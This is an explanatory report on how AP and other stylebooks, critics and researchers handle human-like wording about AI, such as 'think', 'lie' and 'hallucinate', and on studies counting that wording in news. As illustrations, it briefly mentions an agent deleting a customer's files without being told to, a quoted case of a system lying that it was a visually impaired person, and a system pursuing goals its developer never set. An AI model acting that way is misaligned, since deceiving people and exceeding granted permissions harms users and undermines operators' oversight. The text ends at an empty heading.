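# Newsroom style rules for describing AI and their effect on public understanding of risk

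## What stylebooks are and why verbs about AI became a question

A stylebook is a reference guide to the word choice, spelling and usage that a news organisation expects of its writers and editors. Most entries cover small matters. The Associated Press (AP) stylebook, for example, requires "adviser" rather than "advisor" and digits for numbers over nine (Poynter, 2026). Other entries cover what a reporter may call a person, a war or a machine. AP, a US news organisation founded in 1846, first sold its stylebook to the public in 1953. According to Axios' *MAGA's list of AP grievances* (2025), it is a basic text in journalism schools, and most US news outlets consult it first when they set their own rules.

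In August 2023 AP added guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) to its stylebook, including advice that journalists avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). AP repeated the point on X in September 2026, and staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the leading systems, objected in public. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected their replies, including one from an employee who doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements".

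### How a rule at AP reaches other papers

AP is a wire service, or news agency, that gathers news and sells it to other organisations to print or broadcast. New York newspapers set it up to share the cost of reporting from outside their own territory. *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (Hendrix and Rand, 2023) reports that AP has journalists in nearly 100 countries and published 400,000 stories in 2022. Garance Burke, the AP investigative reporter who led the writing of the AI chapter, told Hendrix that half the world's population sees AP content every day. That is AP's own figure, and it counts all AP content, including photographs and football scores, not only stories about AI.

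An AP rule can reach readers of a local paper in two ways. The paper may print an AP story, often with little or no change, as the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) describes, and so publish AP's wording without anyone there having chosen it. The paper's own reporters may also follow AP usage, if the paper chooses to adopt it. Lauren Easton, an AP vice president, told Axios that members and customers decide for themselves what to use. AP dropped the phrase "illegal immigrant" in April 2013, and twenty months later other newsrooms still had no consensus on it, Columbia Journalism Review (2014) reported.

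Anna Jo Bratton, editor of the AP Stylebook, works with a committee of six and takes advice from reporters and outside experts. In PRSA's *From Oxford Commas to AI* (2026), an interview for a public relations trade body, she said she had let AP reporters depart from the style when they did so consistently and on purpose.

AP also has less influence over newspapers than it once did. *AP says it will offer buyouts* (Bauder, 2026) reports that large newspaper companies now supply 10% of AP's income, and that two of the biggest publishers, Gannett and McClatchy, dropped the service in 2024. Meanwhile, technology companies are doing more business with AP, and Google pays for AP news to appear in its Gemini chatbot. Some people therefore read AP's reporting on chatbots in Gemini, which may not keep AP's verbs.

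### Language models, chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and generate it. Given a passage, the model computes which short pieces of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. After this initial training, developers train it further to follow instructions. Burke told Hendrix that audiences might be better off just knowing that these are systems "guessing the next word". That is a fair description of how the model produces its output. How capable such a system can become is a separate question, and the answer has changed a good deal since 2023.

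A chatbot is a program that lets a person type or speak to a language model and get replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made chatbots so familiar that AP, in its guidance, warns writers not to use "ChatGPT" as a name for chatbots in general.

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, using software tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent can open the mail program and send an email that a chatbot could only draft. The AP Stylebook's 58th edition describes agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain what the particular agent is for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). Linguist Emily Bender and computing researcher Nanna Inie, both critics of the way companies sell AI, want a different term. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the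 anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym is ugly.

Reporters who wrote about a spam filter needed few verbs beyond "block" and "flag". Chatbots made the choice harder because they reply to questions in whole sentences, often in the first person, and most everyday English verbs for giving an answer imply that somebody is answering. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a 2024 analysis of news text, found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release. Agents also make it hard to choose the verb's subject, because their steps have consequences outside the conversation and the reporter has to say who or what took them.

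### Describing a system and designing one

Anthropomorphic language gives human traits, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something nonhuman. A writer can use it without believing it. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made this point against AP in the replies that Landymore collected. He noted that an AP film review described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving, and said people routinely use such words "without literal commitment". Researchers who count words in newspapers likewise accept that a tally of "the AI thinks" measures what journalists wrote, not what they or their readers believe.

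*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) separates anthropomorphizing by description, when a journalist, politician or advertiser writes about a system in human terms, from anthropomorphizing by design, when a company builds human-like features into it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, lists the usual design cues, including names, voices, faces, emotional language and use of the first person.

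A stylebook governs how journalists describe AI, not how companies design it. The two overlap in practice because journalists have to report on the product as the company made it. Bender and Inie give the example of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The company chose a person's name, so everyone else must either repeat it or use a phrase like "Anthropic's conversation simulator". Design also matters when measuring the effect of news wording, because a person who chats with a program every evening and reads "I think" each time has a source of belief about AI that no editor controls.

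### Four kinds of human-like wording

Inie and colleagues sort anthropomorphic descriptions into four kinds, which they drew from earlier critical writing.

- **The system as a thinker** (they say "cognizer"): it knows, believes or decides.
- **The system as a doer**: it collects, monitors or chooses. They require some hint of intention or independence here, since a machine can actively process things without anyone taking it for human.
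- **The system as a biological thing**: it has neurons, synapses or a neural net.
- **The system as a speaker**: users ask it things and it tells them things.

To check their judgment about particular words, they used FrameNet, a database that groups words by the situations they describe and names the roles in each. "Imagine", for instance, belongs to a situation that includes a thinker, so a sentence in which software imagines something gives the software the role of thinker.

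The kinds overlap, as Inie and colleagues say. Saying that a computer "decides" describes it as both a thinker and a doer, and saying that it "sees" describes it as both biological and a thinker. The expressions that cause the most argument in news coverage also overlap. Inie and colleagues place "know" among the thinkers, and Bender and Inie place "hallucination", the common name for a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact, under cognition. The other placements below follow from the definitions.

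| Wording | Main kind | What else it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| "The model thinks" | Thinker | Little else |
| "The model knows" | Thinker | Little else |
| "The chatbot lied" | Speaker | Thinker, because a liar believes something other than what he says; doer, because he means to mislead |
| "The chatbot hallucinated" | Thinker | Biological, because the word comes from disturbed perception |
| "The agent went rogue" | Doer | Thinker, if the reader takes it as a decision to disobey |

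"Lie" is the most demanding word in the table because it requires a speaker, a belief and an intention, and a critic can dispute any of the three. "Go rogue" is more ambiguous. The 2026 overview distinguishes functional agency, roughly the capacity to carry out operations, from stronger forms that involve intention or responsibility. "Go rogue" can mean in the weak sense that an agent took steps its operators had not authorised, which computer logs could confirm, or in the strong sense that it rebelled. Columbia Journalism Review's October 2026 column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* rejects the phrase as hype about the supposed humanity of machines.

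Other researchers classify anthropomorphic language differently. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a 2026 study, has categories for sensing, emotion, cognition and volition (as in "the model wants"), but none for speech. Bender and Inie's 2026 list adds emotion, human job titles such as "tutor", and names and pronouns. Two studies of "anthropomorphic language" can therefore have tested rather different words.

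### The claim in four links

Burke gave a causal reason for the guidance. How journalists explain these technologies, she told Hendrix, will have lasting effects on law and public policy, and she repeated it in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots*. For that to hold of a rule about verbs, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The rule changes copy.
2. The changed copy changes what a reader believes about AI.
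3. Changes in many readers' beliefs change public opinion.
4. Public opinion, or the coverage itself, changes policy.

Word counts can show whether copy changed only if there is something to compare them with. ChatGPT came out nine months before AP's chapter on AI and increased human-like wording, so comparing AP stories from before and after August 2023 would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the chatbot. A fairer test compares changes in wording over the same months at outlets that rely on AP and outlets that do not.

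Testing how wording affects what readers believe requires a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which version of the same facts each person reads. Inie and colleagues ran one with 954 people. They invented eight pairs of AI products and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like wording and one without it. Each participant saw both products in every pair, one in each style, and chose between them. Overall, participants did not trust products more when the pitch used human-like wording. But a newspaper's rule also concerns beliefs other than trust in a product, such as how dangerous AI is and who is responsible for it.

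A style rule against describing AI in human-like terms could change readers' views of its danger by an amount too small for most surveys to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-like wording in a story moves a reader's rating of AI's danger by 2 points out of 100, and that individual ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the rule removes only 30% of the human-like phrases people read and the effect shrinks in proportion, it falls to 0.6 points. The experiment would then need about 27,000 people in each group. Repeated exposure over years might add up to a larger effect, or readers might stop noticing the words.

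To study effects on public opinion, researchers can use a natural experiment, a real event that exposes some people to a change more than others. Djourelova's *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023) used AP's ban on "illegal immigrant". Some local outlets had relied heavily on AP copy and others had not, so she could compare views on immigration between people whose local news changed a lot and people whose news changed little. She also checked opinions on unrelated issues, which should not have changed if the wording was responsible. Her study is the closest thing to a template for studying AI wording, though people can also form views of AI by using chatbots, a complication her study did not face.

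Effects on policy are the hardest to trace, because a law has many causes. Useful evidence would include experiments on lawmakers or their staff, and records of what lawmakers say and how they vote. News wording may influence lawmakers without changing public opinion, because they read the news themselves. Hendrix also pointed out that many bills already contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", whose meaning experts still dispute.

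If any one link fails, the rule cannot affect policy by this route. A newsroom might still keep the rule because it believes the banned words are false, which is a question of accuracy that surveys cannot settle.

### Two opposite errors

Critics of human-like wording fear that it makes AI seem more capable, or more to blame, than it is. Inie and colleagues describe how a user who sees a system recognise patterns well may assume that it is equally good at ethical judgment, and hand it decisions it should not make. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that headlines in which AI systems "lie" or "scheme" can imply agency where none exists and draw attention away from the developers. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that such wording exaggerates the threat. The wording could therefore affect readers in opposite ways, since one who takes a chatbot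 for a mind may follow its medical advice and another may be frightened of it.

The opposite error is wording that makes AI seem more inert, and safer, than it is. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied to AP's post that a definition of "think" is faulty if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. His employer has an interest in impressive descriptions of AI, but his argument still has force against the plainest substitutes. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", which leaves out that the statement was false. They would also change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT". That is an improvement when students directed the work, but the same kind of change misleads when an agent has worked for hours unsupervised and done something nobody asked for.

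Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. "The agent panicked and destroyed the files" attributes an emotion to software and omits the company that gave it permission to delete. "The company lost files while using an automated tool" attributes no emotion, but it omits that the software acted unprompted. "The agent, which the company had allowed to change files, deleted them without being told to" avoids both errors but is too long for a headline.

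## What stylebooks say about describing AI

AP advised against describing AI in human terms before its Stylebook had a chapter on AI. In March 2023, Paula Froke, then the Stylebook's editor, announced new entries at a copy editors' conference in Columbus, Ohio. In the entry on ChatGPT, AP advised writers not to attribute human characteristics to that chatbot or similar tools (Meir, *AP Stylebook additions range from ChatGPT to greenwashing*).

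The full entry appears in PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, "Woke" and More* (2023), a digest for journalists. AP's reason was that the tools "do not have thoughts or feelings", although their replies sometimes suggest otherwise. Reporters need this rule for AI tools but not for spreadsheets because such replies can lead them to describe the tools as if they had feelings.

AP issued its rule in March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT came out. That leaves a short period of earlier coverage to compare against when measuring whether the rule changed how reporters wrote.

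### The chapter of August 2023

On 17 August 2023 AP extended its rule against giving chatbots human characteristics to AI systems in general. Meir announced that writers should also avoid gendered pronouns for these systems and remember that the people who build them have biases and aims. An editor can enforce the pronoun rule by searching a story for "she", but the rule on human characteristics takes judgment because AP did not list the characteristics.

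Most of the chapter dealt with reporting rather than wording. AP told journalists to show how a system works, how well it performs, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. It warned them against quoting company representatives' claims about the power of their technology without checking them, and against focusing entirely on the distant future at the expense of present concerns. That last warning could easily affect what readers believe about danger more than any rule about verbs, because it affects which risks journalists cover.

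Garance Burke, who led the writing, told Hendrix and Rand's podcast that she had been thinking about the subject for years. During a fellowship at Stanford University in 2020, she took programming classes and studied how developers build models, then led AP investigations into AI. Colleagues at AP reviewed and discussed her draft, and AP sent it to outside experts, whom she did not name. She wanted to get reporters away from quick stories based on press releases. She told the Reuters Institute that the most common pitfall is coverage that suggests AI models have thoughts, feelings, human capabilities or human-like agency. She also advised against illustrating every AI story with a robot.

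Burke's main argument was about capability. She told Hendrix that human terms often overstate what the systems can do, and that avoiding them keeps reporters to what is accurate "right now". This argument would no longer apply if a system came to do what the human word implies, and Burke said she expected the guidance to change as the industry did. By contrast, the argument that the systems have no feelings does not depend on how well they perform.

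Even Burke found the rule hard to follow in conversation. Speaking to the Reuters Institute about a language model trained on text that includes conspiracy theories, she asked what this means "the model knows as its basis for language". She also spoke of the choices that skewed data might lead a child welfare algorithm to make. An editor would have caught both phrases in written copy, but "knows" was the quickest way to say that the training text had left something in the model that would affect its later output.

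The AP's chapter on AI first appeared online, for subscribers. *The Associated Press stylebook, 2024-2026* (Froke, Bratton and colleagues, 2024) was the first print edition to include it, so newsrooms that worked from the paper book had no chapter on AI until then.

### How AP itself writes about AI

Before the 2026 edition, AP defined AI as computer systems, software or processes that can "emulate aspects of human work and cognition". It added that "such systems are not conscious". This was a stronger statement than the one about ChatGPT's thoughts and feelings, and AP gave no reason for it. Under "artificial general intelligence", the name for a hoped-for system that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, AP wrote that existing systems were "not sentient per se". The words "per se" oddly hedge what is otherwise a flat denial.

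AP's 2023 entry, as reprinted by PR Newswire, described tools such as ChatGPT as "often factually incorrect". AP later changed "often" to "sometimes" but left the sentence about thoughts and feelings the same.

AP's entries also use a good deal of human-like wording. AP writes that models "learn to find patterns", that machine learning systems make or refine "decisions", that people can ask ChatGPT to answer a question, and that outside researchers struggle to understand how it "settles on its responses" and "reaches conclusions". It puts quotation marks around "trained" in one entry but not in others. This wording is not careless. "Learn" has been a technical term in computing for decades, and a reader who sees it in a story about a spam filter does not picture a pupil. But reporters cannot assume that AP's rule bans every verb that also applies to people, because AP uses such verbs itself.

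AP's entry on large language models creates a harder problem because it describes the systems as "increasingly capable of applying the syntax and semantics of human speech". Semantics is the study of meaning, or meaning itself, so AP holds that a language model applies the meanings of words. Since September 2026, AP has also held that a language model does not understand. These positions are consistent if understanding requires more than using meanings correctly. Reporters then need a verb for using meanings correctly, and "apply" is of little use in a news story.

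### The 2026 edition and the September post

AP published the 58th edition of its stylebook in May 2026. Masthead's *New Associated Press Stylebook released* (2026) lists the revised AI chapter among the highlights of the edition, which has more than 200 new and revised entries. Roush picked out three additions, on AI agents, AI slop and vibe coding. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on human characteristics.

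Of the three entries, only the one on agents bears directly on that rule. In 2023 Burke objected to stories implying that AI models exert human-like agency. In 2026 AP defined agents as systems that their makers design to act autonomously. The two positions are consistent if "act" means carrying out steps without a person approving each one, and AP's advice to explain what the particular agent is for suggests that reading. Still, AP now has an approved term that describes software as the one acting.

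"AI slop" means low-quality, mass-produced content made with AI, and the term doesn't attribute human traits to the technology. "Vibe coding" is slang for using AI tools to help write computer code. AP advises writers to avoid the term outside quotations and choose clearer language. AP therefore has a standard way to discourage a popular term without forbidding it, and could treat "hallucinate" the same way.

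On Wednesday 23 September 2026, AP's Stylebook account posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Landymore called the post a reminder. The accompanying instruction, to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics, is nearly the same as the 2023 one and still uses "avoid", which is weaker than "never".

AP's statement of fact changed much more. AP replaced "thoughts or feelings" with four verbs, two of which, "want" and "understand", go beyond thoughts and feelings in the ordinary sense. It left out the remark that the systems can seem to have an inner life. It also left out "right now", so someone who read only the post would take the claim as permanent. Staff at AI companies objected mostly to this claim.

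AP also broadened its definition of anthropomorphizing to ascribing "human traits, emotions or behaviors" to nonhuman things such as animals or inanimate objects. Taken literally, "behaviors" includes writing, talking and driving, which would keep a reporter from describing a self-driving car. AP doesn't seem to read it that way, since its own entry on generative AI describes systems that create text, images and code. But the post is short, and many people who saw it will not have read the entries.

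### Verb by verb

Going by the entries from before the 2026 edition and the September post, the verbs that reporters most often reach for stand as follows.

| Verb | Where AP stands |
|---|---|
| think, feel | AP has discouraged both since 2023, first through the nouns "thoughts" and "feelings" and then by name |
| want, understand | AP names both in the September 2026 post; the earlier entries do not name them |
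| know, believe, lie, scheme | AP names none of these, so the writer has to decide whether each one gives the system a human characteristic |
| hallucinate | AP allows the noun "hallucination" if the writer explains it |
| learn, decide, reach a conclusion | AP uses these, or nouns made from them, in its own entries |
| generate, respond, predict | AP uses these routinely |

The gap in the third row is large. "Lie" attributes more to a system than "think" does, and it makes a more alarming headline. Most editors who took AP's rule seriously would cut "lie," but they would be extending the rule themselves. "Know" is a harder case, because an editor could reasonably allow "the chatbot does not know today's date" on the ground that everyone takes it to mean the program has no access to the date.

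In September, AP told journalists to explain what an AI system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect, Columbia Journalism Review reported. AP does not supply replacement verbs, but following this advice often solves the problem with the verb as well. Instead of writing "The software thinks the tumour is benign", a reporter who asks what the software does will learn that it gives each scan a score, and can write that it scored this one as probably benign. A reporter who asks how well it performs can add how often such scores are wrong. The result is longer but much more useful to a patient. When the reporter cannot find out what the software computed, as often happens with a commercial chatbot, AP's advice leaves the reporter with "said" or "responded".

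### The request to ban "hallucinate"

AP's entry on generative AI attributes the word "hallucination" to AI scientists. AP tells writers who use it to describe it as an issue with the technology that produces falsehoods or inaccurate or illogical information. It adds that some people in the field prefer "confabulation", or simpler terms that avoid a comparison with mental illness. "Confabulation" is an odd way to avoid that comparison, because doctors use the word for the false memories that some patients with brain damage sincerely report.

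In August 2026 someone on the social network Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" in news about AI fabrications, calling it inaccurate and "industry-friendly". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that AP did not seem ready to change its position but might revisit it. PetaPixel is a photography site and paraphrased AP in a few lines, so its report is weak evidence of AP's exact attitude. A month later AP posted its four verbs, which did not include "hallucinate".

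The request combined two complaints about the word "hallucination". The first is that the word is false, because a program that perceives nothing cannot misperceive. The second is that it favours the industry by making a false statement sound like a passing symptom when it might be a defect in a commercial product. AP's condition that writers explain the term partly addresses both complaints, since readers who learn that the program produced a falsehood have the main fact. But headlines, which are all that many people read, have no space for an explanation, though they do have space for "false", "invented" or "wrong", which are all shorter than "hallucination".

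### What other newsrooms have published

Rules on using AI are much easier to find than rules on describing it, and the two are easy to confuse because AP issued both in the same week. On the Wednesday it published standards that barred its own staff from using AI to create publishable content or images, Fortune (2023) reported, and on the Thursday it published the chapter on covering AI. Amanda Barrett, then in charge of news standards at AP, considered the advice on coverage as important as the internal standards, according to Poynter (2023). A newsroom can have a strict policy on one and none on the other, so it might forbid its staff to publish a sentence written by ChatGPT but still let them describe ChatGPT as jealous.

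Other professional bodies have concentrated on how newsrooms use AI. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association whose voluntary ethics code hangs in many newsrooms, revised the code in 2026 for the first time in 12 years. AI was the first reason. Chris Roberts, vice chairman of the society's ethics committee, told Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, that the committee had been thinking about how news organisations use and sometimes misuse AI. The committee's June meeting produced a 967-word draft, which left little room for advice on wording. The board endorsed the changes on 25 September and the members then approved them (Editor and Publisher, *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*).

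The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, published in May 2026, found that journalism organisations had not issued consistent standards on how newsrooms use generative AI or how they cover it. Reporters on the beat were making up their own. They disagreed on how far to distrust what developers say, a question AP's chapter treats as settled. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for The Atlantic, argued that founders who make startling predictions usually believe them and that reporting should reflect this. Ed Zitron, an independent writer and podcaster, answered that the companies have every incentive to mislead. A reporter who agrees with Sun will probably be more willing to repeat a developer's claim that "the model understands" as a sincere technical judgment, while one who agrees with Zitron will probably treat it as advertising.

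Newsrooms have inconsistent standards for describing AI, and some may be in stylebooks that only staff can see. AP sells access to its full chapter on AI. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, has been open about its practice. Its editor, Justin Hendrix, said in August 2023 that it had "more or less" tried to follow principles drawn up at Georgetown University and would also use AP's guidance.

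AP's rule also changes as people pass it on. PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules* describes a webinar for public relations staff by Mignon Fogarty, who teaches grammar to a large audience as Grammar Girl. She told them not to give AI a human name or write that it is "actually excited to help you", and the article adds that AI has no intentions. AP's entries contain no rule on names and don't mention intentions. Both additions are sensible, but a publicist who attended would wrongly think that AP forbids writing about Ava the chatbot.

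### Stricter proposals from outside newsrooms

Before AP wrote its chapter, Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, published an essay called *Artifice and Intelligence*. Her centre would try to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" altogether. Hendrix summarised the principles that she proposed in their place:

- Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works.
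- Point out what the writer cannot find out because a company or government has not been open about it.
- Name the corporations responsible for creating and spreading the product.
- Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, and never to the technology.

AP and Tucker agree on a lot, including the emphasis on who builds the systems. Tucker's advice on secrecy is the most useful part for a newsroom to borrow, because it turns a gap in the reporting into information for the reader. For example, readers learn something about a company from the sentence "The company would not say what data it used." AP's ChatGPT entry similarly notes that outside researchers cannot examine the training data, but AP does not make this a rule.

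Her ban on giving agency to the technology is stricter than anything in AP's text. It works well when software carries out a decision that somebody made. "The state cut her benefits, using software that scored her as a fraud risk" is better than "an algorithm cut her benefits", because the state chose to act on the score. But the ban works badly for steps that no person chose, such as an agent deleting a customer's files unprompted. AP's "AI agent" entry, which lets writers describe software as acting, is better for that case.

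Emily Bender and Nanna Inie go further and object even to everyday words. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) opens by denying that AI can "make up" facts, make "mistakes" or actually answer a question. In their June 2026 list, they ask writers to describe software by what people build it or use it to do, to attribute agency to people, and to avoid flattering metaphors about thought. They admit that the results can be clunky and long, but think the extra effort may do some good.

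Some of the recommended replacements have no drawbacks. "Automatic transcription" is at least as clear as "speech recognition", and "image labeling" describes the task more fully than "image recognition". Changing "the model shows bias" to "the model reflects bias" is a slight improvement, because "reflects" suggests that the bias has a source. Changing "mistakes" to "errors" is unlikely to affect anyone who isn't looking for the difference.

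Other recommended replacements give the reader less information, such as "success condition" for "goal". "Success condition" fits the target a developer sets during training, but not a system that, after training, steadily works towards something its developer never set. Safety researchers worry about that case, and a writer who could only say "success condition" would have trouble explaining why. The same guidance offers no replacements for emotional words such as "struggles" and "coax", on the ground that computers have no emotional states to describe. But a journalist can replace "ChatGPT struggles with long sums" with "ChatGPT often gets long sums wrong".

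The changes that demand the most of readers concern speech. Instead of "ask", "say", "inform" and "discuss", writers should use verbs suited to computers, such as "input" and "output", and call a chatbot a "conversation simulator". AP does not follow this advice in its ChatGPT entry, where it writes that people can ask ChatGPT to answer a question and recommends "chatbot" as the generic term. AP also accepts "AI" in headlines, while Bender and Inie would keep the term for the industry and the ideology and call the technology "probabilistic automation", though they concede that this does not suit everything sold as AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name was a marketing term from its first use in a 1955 grant proposal, and that it groups together systems as different as protein-structure predictors and chess programs. AP mentions the debate over the word "intelligence"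 but uses the term anyway. A news agency could hardly avoid it, because readers search for "AI" and lawmakers write it into bills.

Campaign groups also state the underlying claim more strongly than AP does. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, writes that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything", while AP writes only "do not". "Cannot" is also a prediction about every future system, and a style rule does not need that prediction.

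### One sentence under each rule

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer she has 90 days to claim a refund. The real limit is 30 days, and none of the airline's documents mention 90. A reporter writes, "Tern Air's chatbot, Ava, thought she knew the refund rules and hallucinated a 90-day deadline." The airline, the chatbot and its supplier, Oxbow, are invented. Each stylebook rule would lead to a different rewrite of the reporter's sentence.

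| Rule | Rewritten sentence | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP's entries before the 2026 edition | "Tern Air's chatbot, Ava, gave a customer a false 90-day refund deadline, the kind of error AI scientists call a hallucination." | Short, and it puts the falsehood before the jargon | Omits that the chatbot showed no doubt, which "thought she knew" conveyed |
| AP's September 2026 post | "Tern Air's chatbot, which Oxbow built to answer refund questions, gave a customer a false 90-day deadline. The airline would not say how often the chatbot gets the rules wrong." | Names the builder and raises the question of how often this happens | Needs a second sentence and a call to the airline |
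| Tucker's principles | "Tern Air used Oxbow's text-generating software to answer a customer's refund question, and gave her a false 90-day deadline. Neither company has disclosed how it tested the software." | Makes the airline answerable for what it told her | Could suggest that an employee chose the figure |
| Bender and Inie's list | "When a customer typed in a refund question, Tern Air's conversation simulator output a 90-day deadline that contradicts the airline's rules." | No reader will imagine a person called Ava | Some readers will not realise that this is a chatbot |

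All four rewrites omit the one useful thing in the original, that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline as confidently as it would have given the right one. That matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot, and a reporter can restore it without a mental verb: "Tern Air's chatbot told a customer, with no hint of doubt, that she had 90 days to claim a refund. The limit is 30." Bender and Inie would object to "told", while AP leaves the choice to the writer.

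## What news articles actually write

Journalists pair AI with verbs of thought less often than the argument over AP's rule suggests. The largest count, by Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith, appeared in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025. They searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of English-language news, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "know", "learn" and "need".

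The most common pairing with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times. With "ChatGPT" it was "knows", which appeared 32 times. The 661 uses of "AI needs" come to about one in every 30 million words of the collection, but this rate makes the habit look rarer than it is because most of those words aren't about AI. A better denominator would be the number of sentences in which a journalist described AI as doing anything.

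The four researchers also looked at what the verbs meant in context. "AI needs data" humanises AI only weakly, since people also say that a car needs petrol. "AI needs to be trained" is weaker still, because people do the training. "AI needs to understand the real world" is stronger, because understanding is something people do with their minds. Even "learns" did not always treat the technology as a person, News From The States reported in an interview with Aune and Mackiewicz. The two had expected to find humanising language everywhere, and Aune called the result "the exact opposite of what I was expecting."

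### Before and after ChatGPT

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund studied a shorter period in more detail in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India, and contain 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

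The researchers then used software to label each sentence with FrameNet, the database of situations and roles that Inie and colleagues used for their four kinds of wording. They kept the sentences in which "AI" filled a role that normally belongs to a person, mostly thinker or speaker. They found 190 such sentences from before ChatGPT's release (3.22% of the sentences) and 1,011 from after it (2.33%). The number rose fivefold even though the share fell, because these sites published far more about AI, with 842 articles a month in the sample, up from 132. People who read the news in general would have seen such wording much more often than before, while those who read only AI stories would have seen it a little less often.

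Part of the fall came from one cliché. In 2022 many sites ran AI-generated pictures of how celebrities might age, under lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70". Such lines made up more than a fifth of the human-like sentences before ChatGPT and were much rarer afterwards. The human-like sentences that grew most were about communication, as in "AI said".

The method may also have missed much of that growth. The researchers' filter accepted "AI" with at most three characters on either side, so it caught "the AI said" but not "ChatGPT said" or "the AI system said". When they looked at "ChatGPT" separately, its most common roles mostly involved communication. If reporters switched from "AI" to "ChatGPT" after November 2022, the measured share of human-like sentences could have fallen even though readers saw at least as many of them.

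The subject matter of the articles changed more than the verbs did. Two coders each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned fraud and abuse, and vague threats roughly doubled. Readers who grew more afraid of AI in early 2023 may have done so because they read more stories about harm, so an experiment on the verbs' effect has to hold that content fixed.

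### The pronoun test

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, avoided lists of words altogether. Their measure relies on the fact that English speakers call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". They hide the name of the technology in a sentence and use a language model to fill the gap. If "he" and "she" are likelier than "it", the sentence frames the technology as human. The score is the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

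A = log (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0 means that "it" and a human pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human pronoun is about 2.7 times more likely. The average in a random sample of their sentences was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times more likely. Most writing about technology is therefore far from treating it as a person.

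Cheng and colleagues scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers, and the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited some of those papers. The news text scored higher than the abstracts. Scores rose over 15 years in the abstracts, but the researchers found no significant rise in the news text. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", which could all appear in sports reporting. The gap between headlines and abstracts may therefore come partly from the headline format, which is short and favours a subject doing something to an object.

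The test can also give a sentence a high score even when its writer denies, as AP does, that the software thinks. One of the high-scoring news sentences that Cheng and colleagues print reads "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". The denial still puts the software where a person would normally appear in the sentence.

### One sentence, two methods

*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes a news report about a program that had to answer whether it was human: "the system lied and said it was a person with a visual impairment".

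A researcher using FrameNet starts with the verbs. "Said" belongs to a situation that FrameNet calls Statement, which has a Speaker and a Message. "Lied" belongs to one for deception, which also has a Speaker. The system fills the Speaker role both times, so the sentence is anthropomorphic. The result is only a yes or a no, so "said" alone would have been enough. Ryazanov and colleagues would have left this sentence out of their count because its subject is "the system", but they would have included it if the subject were "the AI".

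For the pronoun test, the researcher hides "the system" and asks the model what belongs in front of "lied and said". If, to use invented numbers, the model gives human pronouns a total probability of 0.60 and "it" a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 12 and the score is about 2.5, far above the average. For "The company tested the system for a month", probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20 would give a score of about −3. Unlike the FrameNet method, this test measures degree, so it could rank "lied" above "responded". However, an editor could not tell from the score why a sentence ranked high or which word to change.

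The mental-verb search would not find the sentence, because "lied" and "said" are not mental verbs and it contains neither "AI" nor "ChatGPT".

### Why the counts disagree

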